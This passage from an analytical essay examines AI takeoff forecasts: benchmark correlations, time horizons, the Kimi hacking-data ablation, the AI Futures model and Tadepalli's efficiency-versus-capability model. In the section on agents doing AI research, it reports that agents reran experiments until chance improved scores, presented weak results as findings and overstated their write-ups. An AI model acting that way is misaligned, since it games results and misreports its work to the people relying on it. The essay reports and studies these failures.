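Other methods also find a strong common factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks, and the correlation is nearly as high for benchmarks in different subjects (0.68) as for those in the same subject (0.79). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 39 models and 14 benchmarks and also found that models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold.

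Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to identify what one number leaves out. This method finds the few weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation. The first component is general capability, which has positive weights on every benchmark listed and captures about half of the variation. The second separates models that are good at working as agents but weak at vision and very hard mathematics from models with the opposite profile. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. This component is only borderline significant, and the remaining ones look like noise.

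Adding dimensions soon leaves too few scores to estimate all the unknowns. The one-scale formula has 255 unknowns (179 model capabilities, 38 benchmark difficulties and 38 benchmark slopes), with about five scores for each. Using two abilities per model and two slopes per benchmark raises the total to 472, with fewer than three scores for each unknown. Using four of each raises it to 906, with about one and a half.

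*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) models test scores using four abilities: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agentic work and performance on older question-answering tests. This model predicted left-out scores much better than a model with one dimension. But only 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs gave different sets of abilities until the Lab added two assumptions, one of which was that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. The comparison with one dimension also included human test-takers, who find abstract puzzles easy and graduate science hard, the reverse of many AIs. Some of the improvement must therefore come from distinguishing people from AIs, which doesn't help rank the AIs.

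Even the number of dimensions an analysis finds depends on its sample. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 analyses, in which Burnell and colleagues found three factors and Ilić found a single general factor. A second ability added to a forecast may therefore reflect only which tests people happened to run.

One-number forecasts also have a respectable record. A straight line fitted to capability scores up to September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated progress over the next year, even though reasoning models had just arrived. Early compute-based forecasts badly underestimated how fast effective compute would grow, but that error isn't evidence against the link between effective compute and ability.

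### Why past correlation may not last

AI abilities may be correlated because laboratories have increased model size, training data, spending and the range of training tasks all at once since 2019. Almost any two abilities would have risen together over that period, even if neither helped the other. Similarly, shoe size predicts vocabulary well among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Bigger shoes don't improve a child's vocabulary, and the correlation nearly disappears among ten-year-olds alone.

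Epoch AI warns that the range of models covered affects its own correlations. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models so far apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, and developers can only improve a model by raising that ability. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay to develop them all because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic focused on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a result. Developers' heavy spending on specialised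 training data may be stronger evidence.

The difference matters little if laboratories keep scaling compute, data and algorithms together, but it matters much more for takeoff. In a software intelligence explosion, progress comes from algorithms alone, and their gains can be very unequal across tasks. A correlation from years when all three inputs grew is weak evidence about a period when only algorithms improve. The experiment by Whitfill and colleagues avoids part of this problem by holding algorithms fixed, but it doesn't test what happens when a developer changes the subjects a model trains on.

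Observing the whole field for longer won't settle the question either. Davidson allows AGI to consist of many narrow systems, so on his reading the nested-order test applies to the set of tasks that at least one existing AI can do. That set can only grow as long as old models stay available, so it passes the test automatically. A forecaster needs to know whether a different mix of investment would have led AI to master tasks in a different order. Finding out requires changing one input while holding the others fixed.

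### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without hacking data

The Chinese laboratory Moonshot ran an experiment of this kind before releasing its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026. Moonshot had noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily with further training. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). For the public version, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then gave each version three attempts at writing working exploits for recently disclosed flaws.

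The results, with the earlier Kimi K3 for comparison, come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

| Model | Exploit tasks solved | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 0.5 |
| K3.1 Pro, hacking material removed | 81% | 4.3 |
| K3.1 Pro, hacking material kept | 90.5% | 9.5 |

The case gives some support to both sides. Most of the improvement over K3 remained without the hacking material, so general training must carry over to hacking on a large scale, as in the deep world. But the two versions of K3.1 Pro share a base model and most of their training, so effective compute can't easily explain the 9.5-point difference between them.

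That difference was enough to change how Moonshot's model ranked against a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. By Moonshot's count, V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks, fewer than the version with hacking material but more than the public version, which lacked it. However, the comparison covers only hacking. If removing the material also made the model slightly worse at everything else, a defender of one scale could say the public version has a little less effective compute.

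Kimi K3 scored close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks but far behind them in hacking and mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, used 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 scored 32%, against an average of about 76% for the leading American models (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). The leading models gained full control of the target on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did so on none.

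K3 may have had a different mix of abilities from its rivals. Or it may have been weaker overall, and popular benchmarks overstated its ability. In that case, a single scale still works, but those benchmarks are a poor measure of where K3 falls on it. K3's weak performance in mathematics fits the second explanation. A task that K3 does well and the leading models fail would be much better evidence against the one-dimensional assumption than any number of tasks on which K3 trails them.

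### Time horizons in different domains

METR looked for uneven progress between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving software:

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
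| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Not comparable | About 20 months |

Computer use was about two years behind the first group but improving about as fast. Part of the gap may come from poor tools, since inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures that one benchmark's developers examined. METR treats each estimate as noisy, and many of the benchmarks have no measured human times.

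These gaps are compatible with the one-dimensional assumption, because a modeller can give computer-use tasks higher thresholds than software tasks of the same length and space the thresholds for driving further apart. A single number then still determines the order in which AI becomes able to do the tasks. But the data rule out using the software horizon as a measure for all tasks, for example by assuming that an AI with a one-week software horizon can do any week-long job. In its more recent *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

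Self-driving is harder to fit on the scale. Tesla trains its own system on its own driving data, so the largest training run in the world may have little to do with how fast its cars improve. The nine benchmarks also leave out most of the economy. METR points out that they barely test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

### Scales without equal steps

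Even if a single number ranks models perfectly, equal differences in that number may not represent equal differences in capability. An increase of ten degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI capability is known to have this property.

The S-curve in the one-scale formula determines how far apart models are in capability. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and so does going from 73% to 88%. Ho and colleagues chose that curve because it is simple. Another S-curve might fit the scores about as well and rank the models in nearly the same order, but change the distances between them. IQ has the same weakness, because test designers set the size of a point by convention.

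Time horizons are measured in hours, which are equal units of time, but an extra hour of task length need not reflect an equal gain in ability. METR's horizon rose from about one hour to 27 in the 20 months to November 2026. That rise makes up 96% of the horizon's total growth up to that date if growth is measured in hours, but 29% if it is measured in doublings from a one-second task. The Kimi results are ambiguous in the same way. Removing the hacking material eliminated a sixth of the improvement over K3 measured in percentage points, but more than a quarter measured in log odds.

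Progress can look steady or explosive depending on the scale used to measure it. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved linearly, by 0.55 capability units a year. They calculate that the same progress multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 every year. Training loss also has exact units, but halving a model's prediction error doesn't make it twice as capable.

Changes in the tests can also distort the scale. In the same data, the growth rate nearly doubled in about April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Around then, developers began to train reasoning models, and benchmark designers began to publish more tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If the new tests separate models more finely than the old ones, steady progress can look like an acceleration. The detection method also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none.

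How much this matters depends on the step of the takeoff model:

| Step | What the scale has to provide |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether AI can do a task (E ≥ θ) | Order |
| Listing tasks in the order of automation | Order |
| Extrapolating a trend to date a threshold | Equal steps |
| Assuming a straight line or an S-curve of thresholds | Equal steps |
| Calculating how fast software improves itself | Ratios |

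Effective compute has an advantage over a capability index because it has a physical unit. Multiplying the number of chips by ten increases compute tenfold, however many chips a developer starts with. The software multiplier has this property only if better algorithms give the same gain at every scale and for every task. Problems arise when a forecaster uses a benchmark index or a time horizon to set the thresholds or to measure how fast software is improving.

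The last row is the most sensitive to how software is measured. In the growth equation used by *GATE*, a software intelligence explosion requires p, the return to research effort, to exceed d, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Suppose p is 1 and d is 1.5, so progress fades. If a forecaster instead measures software with an index that quadruples whenever true efficiency doubles, the same history gives a d of 0.75. If the forecaster also assumes that AI research effort grows in proportion to the index, the model predicts an explosion.

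Whitfill and colleagues assume that each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Using OpenAI's projections of its computing budget, they estimate that AI will reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. But in their data, the horizon levels off slightly at the largest training runs, and the delay would be longer if this continued.

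### How much misfit a forecast can tolerate

Whether a violation of the fixed order matters for a forecast depends on how the errors are spread across tasks. The ten-task economy goes from 20% to 100% automation in eight years, and its thresholds can be wrong in two ways. In the first, each task's date is off by an independent random amount, with a standard deviation of two years (one OOM at that economy's rate of growth). In the second, seven dates are exactly right, but D, G and J are automated four years late because they all depend on an ability that lags.

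| Thresholds | Root-mean-square error per task | R² between forecast and actual dates | AI can do half the tasks | AI can do all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 0 | 1 | Year 3 | Year 8 |
| Random scatter | 2.0 years | About 0.65 | About year 3 | About year 9 |
| Three tasks lag | 2.2 years | 0.79 | Year 4 | Year 12 |

With random scatter, some tasks are automated early and others late, so the automated share hardly changes in the middle of the range. Full automation is delayed by about a year because it depends on the last task. The lagging group delays full automation by four years, even though the typical error is almost the same and the correlation is higher. Forecasters therefore can't rely on a high R² to predict when takeoff will end.

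When growth is half an OOM a year, a lag of half an OOM is enough to delay full automation by a year, while at 1.03 OOMs a year the same delay takes a lag of about one OOM. Computer use was two years behind software and improving at a similar rate, so it would delay full automation by up to two years if nothing else was slower.

A group of tasks on which AI also improves more slowly falls further behind every year. Ten doublings of the time horizon, a factor of about 1,000, take 3.3 years at one doubling every four months, but almost 17 years at the rate METR found for self-driving. If the economy can't do without these tasks, the date of full automation depends on when AI can do them, almost regardless of how well one number predicts the rest. Forecasters can look for such groups by checking the errors of a one-scale fit separately for each kind of work, but only for work that a benchmark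 already covers.

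## Giving coding, research taste and other work separate tracks

When AI lags on one group of tasks, the smallest change to the standard model is to give that group its own automation curve. Effective compute still determines how much of each kind of work is automated, but the same amount can fully automate one kind and very little of another. Davidson's model separates AI research from the rest of the economy in this way. The AI Futures model goes further and separates coding from research taste within AI research.

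### A head start for AI research

Davidson sets lower thresholds for automating research on chips and algorithms than for automating the wider economy, so AI can automate that research sooner. In an example from the Open Philanthropy report, AI can automate 40% of research tasks when it can automate 20% of tasks in the economy. Davidson also expects short delays in using AI for this research, because customers never see the work and it faces fewer regulations.

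In the ten-task economy, this head start shortens takeoff. Suppose every research threshold is one OOM below the matching threshold in the economy, and half of the growth in effective compute comes from research that AI can speed up. AI then takes 3.0 years to go from 20% to 80% of the economy's tasks, compared with 4.2 years if research and the economy share the same thresholds. The same effect lowers the median takeoff time in Davidson's simulations from about four years to about three.

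Takeoff measured on research tasks is longer, with a median of 4.3 years, because it starts earlier, when AI barely speeds up research. In the ten-task economy, AI reaches 20% of research tasks 1.7 years before it reaches 20% of the economy's tasks, and going from 20% to 100% of research tasks takes 4.7 years.

Davidson ranks the size of the head start fifth among the parameters that affect takeoff speed. The requirement for full automation and the effective FLOP gap come first and second.

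### How the AI Futures model divides research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, makes a finer division in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Coding determines how fast a company can run experiments, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software = research effort ÷ software^β

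As before, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. (The second line leaves out a constant.)

As AI automates coding along its logistic curve, it also becomes more efficient at the tasks it can already do. The elasticity of substitution between coding tasks is only one third, so the tasks left to humans are a severe bottleneck. Coding labour also has diminishing returns, so a hundred times as much counts as only about ten times as much.

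Experiments need chips as well as code, so there is a limit to how much even unlimited coding would speed up research. The modellers' 90% interval for that limit runs from 2-fold to 201-fold, which is too wide to show whether automated coding would transform research or only help somewhat.

Research taste has its own curve. A typical researcher at an AI company has a taste of 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, so each experiment they choose is worth 3.7 times as much. AI's position on this human scale, measured in standard deviations, rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. AI replaces the researchers it surpasses, starting with the weakest, so the company's average taste barely changes until AI surpasses most of the staff.

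The scale continues beyond the human range, where nobody can check it. Thomas Kwa, who built METR's simpler model, pointed out that on this scale an AI nine standard deviations above the typical researcher would have ideas roughly 50 times as good, and he doubted that anyone could know this. The modellers' evidence for the scale's shape is a survey of 12 people, which covers only human researchers.

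Two milestones divide the forecast into three stages. The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researcher's taste and so makes all human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

### The level needed for an Automated Coder

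The amount of effective compute an Automated Coder requires is unknown, so the December 2025 version of the model estimates it from time horizons. The modellers calculate how effective compute would have grown with only human researchers, which lets them express METR's trend as task length against effective compute instead of dates. They then extend the trend to the time horizon they think an Automated Coder needs. The coding curve reaches 100% at that level of effective compute, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today sets the curve's slope.

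The required horizon is a guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, originally chose three years, while Eli Lifland chose about 125. Kwa considered both far longer than necessary. One argument for a very long horizon is that it compensates for the tacit knowledge that real projects require but test tasks don't.

The guess matters less than whether each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the last. The table assumes a starting horizon of one hour, a first doubling that takes five months, steady growth in effective compute, and 2,000 working hours in a year.

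| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Wait if every doubling is equally hard | Wait if each doubling is 10% easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11.0 | 4.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 3 years | 12.6 | 5.2 years | 3.1 years |
| 125 years | 17.9 | 7.5 years | 3.5 years |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, so the exact horizon required hardly matters. Early data can't easily distinguish this case from one with a constant doubling time. After a year, the horizon is 6.1 hours if doubling times shrink and 5.3 hours if they stay constant, a difference smaller than the usual uncertainty in such measurements.

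In the full model, Kwa of METR found that changing this one parameter could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The range is wider than in the table partly because compute growth slows over time, which delays late dates further. The modellers prefer to assume that each doubling is easier than the last because they expect AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which requires the horizon to become infinite. That is a reason to expect the trend to bend upward at some point, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, assuming that all doublings are equally hard delays the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time seen since 2024 brings it back to 2030.

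### When better taste is enough to accelerate progress

After AI has taken over coding, a shortage of chips for experiments limits what more coding can achieve, so further acceleration depends mainly on research taste. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If physical compute and coding stay fixed, one doubling of software makes experiments 2^m times as valuable but makes further progress 2^β times as hard. Progress accelerates if m is greater than β. The modellers call this a taste-only singularity, and it is one way to get a software intelligence explosion.

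The same quantities show how quickly progress speeds up or slows down:

time for one doubling of taste ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(β/m − 1)

In December, the median values were 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, so each doubling would take about 20% longer than the last. If the first took three months, ten doublings would take about six and a half years. In the older model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last, so with the same three-month start, ten doublings would take about ten months.

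Successive doublings got faster in 38% of the December simulations, and 17% of them were at least as aggressive as the older model. A fast takeoff is still possible if doublings slow down, because the full model also includes growth in physical compute and some help from coding.

The median is close to the dividing line. In August 2026, Lifland raised the estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 and the estimate of the best researchers' advantage from 3.7 to 4, partly because of an unpublished evaluation of research taste. By a rough calculation with β unchanged, each doubling would then take only 7% longer than the last. Kokotajlo's values of 3 and 4 for the same two parameters would make each doubling about 11% shorter than the last. A modest disagreement about research taste, which researchers have barely begun to measure, can therefore change whether a forecast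 shows progress accelerating or fading.

### How the forecasts have moved

The December 2025 model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model. Giving partial automation a weaker effect on research added about two years, the largest change. The old model implicitly assumed that software gains never get harder to find, so a permanent doubling of research effort would permanently double the pace of progress. Slower growth in compute and staff, counting experiment compute as a separate input, and revised estimates of other parameters each added about a year.

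Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was 2032, with a 10% chance that it would arrive before mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. Kokotajlo's median was around the end of 2029. Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within three years. The model's estimate was 43%, but the model leaves out AI's contribution to designing and making chips.

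In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forward to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. Time horizons had grown faster than expected, so Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one after seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do. At four months per doubling, that change alone shortens the forecast by about six months.

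In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two ways to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. Their preferred one uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

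This method is much less sensitive to its assumptions than extrapolating time horizons. If uplift in August was only 1.04, the low end of a METR study, the date moves to 2030. But the growth rate relies heavily on surveys of Anthropic staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Staff probably overestimate the benefit, which distorts the growth estimate unless the bias stays constant.

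The other new method extrapolates revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the modellers guess how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company devotes to customers, so it is a less direct measure of coding ability. Kokotajlo found it encouraging that the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts, because one person chose the parameters for all three methods. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

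The August update changed the dates only slightly, but a much larger revision followed in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

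METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. At the low end, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2-fold. We can infer little about research taste even from the central estimate, because the model's figures imply that unlimited coding alone could probably at least double the pace of research. A company could therefore reach 1.7-fold with AI that has no research taste.

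### Where a one-track model stops

Kwa's model uses a single curve for all AI research and gives a median date of 2032 for 99% automation. Lifland's December median for an Automated Coder was also 2032, although Kokotajlo's was earlier. The two models give similar dates because a company's average research taste hardly rises in the early years. Until coding is almost fully automated, both forecasts depend mostly on a logistic automation curve and on assumptions about how compute and staff will grow.

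The difference appears once AI can do the work as well as people. In Kwa's model, AI can take over a research task, but the model has no variable for how much better than a person it does the task. An AI with a typical researcher's taste and one with far better taste than the best researcher would both count as having automated the work.

In the AI Futures model, these two AIs have very different effects. With the December median for m, going from a typical researcher's taste to the best researcher's takes 7.6 doublings of effective compute (2.3 OOMs), or about two years if effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as in Kwa's model. An equal further gain makes the AI's experiments about 14 times as valuable as a typical researcher's. The AI's taste at the time of the Automated Coder also affects the length of the second stage, by about eight months per standard deviation at that growth rate.

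Kwa therefore uses the simple model to estimate when AI will automate research, but not how fast progress will be afterwards. That progress could be much faster if superhuman taste makes AI development far more efficient. The taste curve adds about six parameters, most of them hard to estimate. Kokotajlo trusts the AI Futures model less on takeoff than on the date of an Automated Coder, for which there is more evidence.

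### Agents that can code but struggle with research

Recent experiments support treating coding and research taste separately, although they don't divide the two cleanly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power. The papers' original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

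The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. It proposed research directions much like the authors' own, then tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. In both runs, it abandoned its most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agent usually added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

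The agent was therefore weaker at judging evidence and changing course than at proposing ideas. The forecasting model's single taste curve combines all these skills. A second run on one paper with a different AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all the failures. Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the submissions were poor enough for the rejections to be clear anyway.

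A test by Epoch AI measured success more objectively. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and its improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both agents reran almost identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups overstated the results.

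Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still failed to match it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the human method, then gave up after several experiments had negative results. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, and not only having them, remains a bottleneck. Such a failure is hard to assign to one curve, because a mistake in the code would count as poor coding, while abandoning a good method after a few bad results would count as poor research taste.

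The AI company Prime Intellect tested agents on improving an existing training method and found large gaps between models in how they chose experiments, carried them out and interpreted noisy results. No agent produced a fundamentally new method. One would expect differences at every stage if stronger models are better at both coding and taste, so this result is weaker evidence for separate curves.

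Taste may also be improving quickly. The August update cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Kirgis and colleagues instead tested open-ended questions, where an agent has to decide what would count as an answer. According to *How AI is being used to build AI*, a November 2026 primer from Britain's AI Security Institute, AI agents write code and run experiments at AI companies, while people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

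### Several curves, still one number

The AI Futures model can represent an AI that is excellent at coding and poor at research, because its curves for coding and research taste can be far apart. But each level of effective compute still corresponds to one level of coding and one level of taste, regardless of what a company trains its AI on.

The simulations don't remove this restriction. Each run draws different values for how fast coding and taste improve, so AI may have better taste at the time of the Automated Coder in one run than in another. This variation represents the forecasters' uncertainty about the curves, but nobody within a run can change the relationship between them. Davidson's model has the same restriction, because a company can't increase research's head start over the economy by training AI only for research.

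Suppose an Automated Coder is two OOMs of effective compute away, research taste equal to the best researcher's is 3.5 OOMs away, and effective compute grows by one OOM a year. A company then discovers a training method that improves taste as much as 100 times more compute would, but does nothing for coding. Taste now reaches that level after 1.5 years, and the Automated Coder arrives after two. A modeller using one software multiplier might count the discovery as a tenfold improvement in both, and would then forecast the Automated Coder first, after one year, and the best researcher's taste after 2.5 years.

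The August update shows results on Epoch AI's capabilities index by default instead of in effective compute. Lifland and colleagues explain that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". But in their model the index is a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so changing the units doesn't make the order of coding and taste milestones any less fixed.

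## Separating what AI can do from how cheaply it does it

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) divides AI progress differently from the AI Futures model, separating the range of research tasks AI can do from the amount of work a fixed stock of chips can do on those tasks. In its model, a software intelligence explosion requires fast enough progress on both.

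### The problem with a single total of research effort

Most models of a software intelligence explosion build on a 1995 growth model by Jones, in which the pace of progress depends on a single total of research effort. In that model, researchers differ only in how much they add to the total. If a brilliant researcher adds as much as 1,000 average ones, then 1,001 average researchers would make faster progress than the brilliant one.

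The standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli, who gives this example, considers it implausible. The model also implies that enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one.

Some experimental evidence supports this objection. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The returns to spending on human labour, at about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one problem, so they show that extra AI effort can stop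 helping but not how often it does.

### Two margins

Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the output AI produces on them per unit of inference compute. Since the number of chips is fixed, efficiency determines how many researchers' worth of work AI supplies.

Both terms are narrower here than in everyday use. If a new AI writes better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts the improvement as efficiency, because the model treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a task. The Radford problem therefore remains on a smaller scale, since the model assumes that enough cheap attempts at choosing a research direction equal one excellent choice. This kind of assumption is easy to accept for debugging but much harder to accept for research taste.

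An example shows how the two margins interact. Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The table gives research output, scaled so that the 100 researchers produce 100 without AI.

| | AI supplies the labour of 100 researchers | AI supplies the labour of 10,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do 50% of tasks | 200 | 396 |
| AI can do 99% of tasks | 200 | 10,100 |

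When AI can do only half the tasks, a hundred times as much AI labour barely doubles output, because the tasks left to humans cap output at 400. Raising the share to 99% without adding AI labour doesn't increase output, because the company still has the equivalent of 200 workers. Making both changes raises output about fiftyfold.

### The two conditions

Tadepalli links both margins to a single level of technology:

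growth rate of technology = constant × research^p ÷ technology^d

share of tasks left to people = technology^−μ

efficiency = constant × technology^η

As in *GATE*, p accounts for duplicated work and d accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The exponents μ and η set how quickly better technology widens the range of tasks AI can do and makes AI cheaper to run.

Research output has two upper limits. It can't exceed the combined labour of people and AI, which eventually grows in proportion to technology^η. Nor can it exceed the human-task ceiling, which grows in proportion to technology^(μ/(1 − s)), where s is the elasticity of substitution. In the long run, research follows whichever limit grows more slowly. Progress accelerates only if research^p outgrows technology^d, so both of these have to hold:

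efficiency returns = p × η ÷ d > 1

capability returns = p × μ ÷ ((1 − s) × d) > 1

If efficiency returns were 1.5, each doubling of cumulative research would produce 1.5 doublings of AI labour. Capability returns are the number of doublings of the human-task ceiling per doubling of cumulative research.

If only efficiency returns are above one, AI labour becomes abundant, but the number of tasks left to people shrinks too slowly, and those tasks eventually hold back progress. If only capability returns are above one, AI can do more and more of the research, but the supply of AI labour doesn't grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of automated researchers.

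These conditions apply to the long run, and progress can speed up temporarily even if one fails. In the table, a company with 10,000 researchers' worth of AI labour gains about 25-fold when AI's share of tasks rises from 50% to 99%. A laboratory that can already run more AI researchers than it has suitable tasks for could get a similar speed-up. If its efficiency returns are below one, the speed-up ends once AI labour becomes scarce.

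### Working out the returns from growth rates

Technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure p, d, μ and η separately. But when research and technology both grow at steady rates, p times the growth of research equals d times the growth of technology. Substituting this into the two conditions removes the exponents:

efficiency returns = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research

capability returns = rate at which the share left to people shrinks ÷ ((1 − s) × growth in research)

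The unit of technology no longer matters, because neither ratio would change if we replaced the technology level with its square. This avoids one weakness of forecasts that measure software progress with a capability index, which is that the index's steps may not be equal.

Tadepalli uses time horizons to infer how fast the human share shrinks, multiplying the tail index k by the growth of the horizon. Only growth due to software counts, because the number of chips is fixed.

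The calibration therefore needs six inputs. Growth rates are in natural logarithms per year, so 0.69 is a doubling every year.

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 |
| Growth in research staff | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| Growth in time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 |
| Share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| Tail index, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
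| Elasticity of substitution, s | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

The baseline returns are:

efficiency: 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

capability: (1.31 × 1.93 × 0.46) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.47

Tadepalli reports 3.45 for capability because the unrounded software share is slightly below 0.46. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. It also cuts the share of work left to people by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the human-task ceiling 11-fold.

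At these values, an explosion would start very slowly. The model's long-run growth rate rises by a factor of 2^(r − 1) for each doubling of cumulative research (after allowing for duplicated effort), where r is the lower of the two returns. With r at 1.07, the growth rate rises by only 5% per doubling. At 2.52, the top of Tadepalli's interval for efficiency returns, it would almost triple. Both cases count as a software intelligence explosion, so passing the test doesn't imply rapid takeoff.

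### How uncertain the result is

Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times:

| | Baseline | Median | 95% interval | Draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

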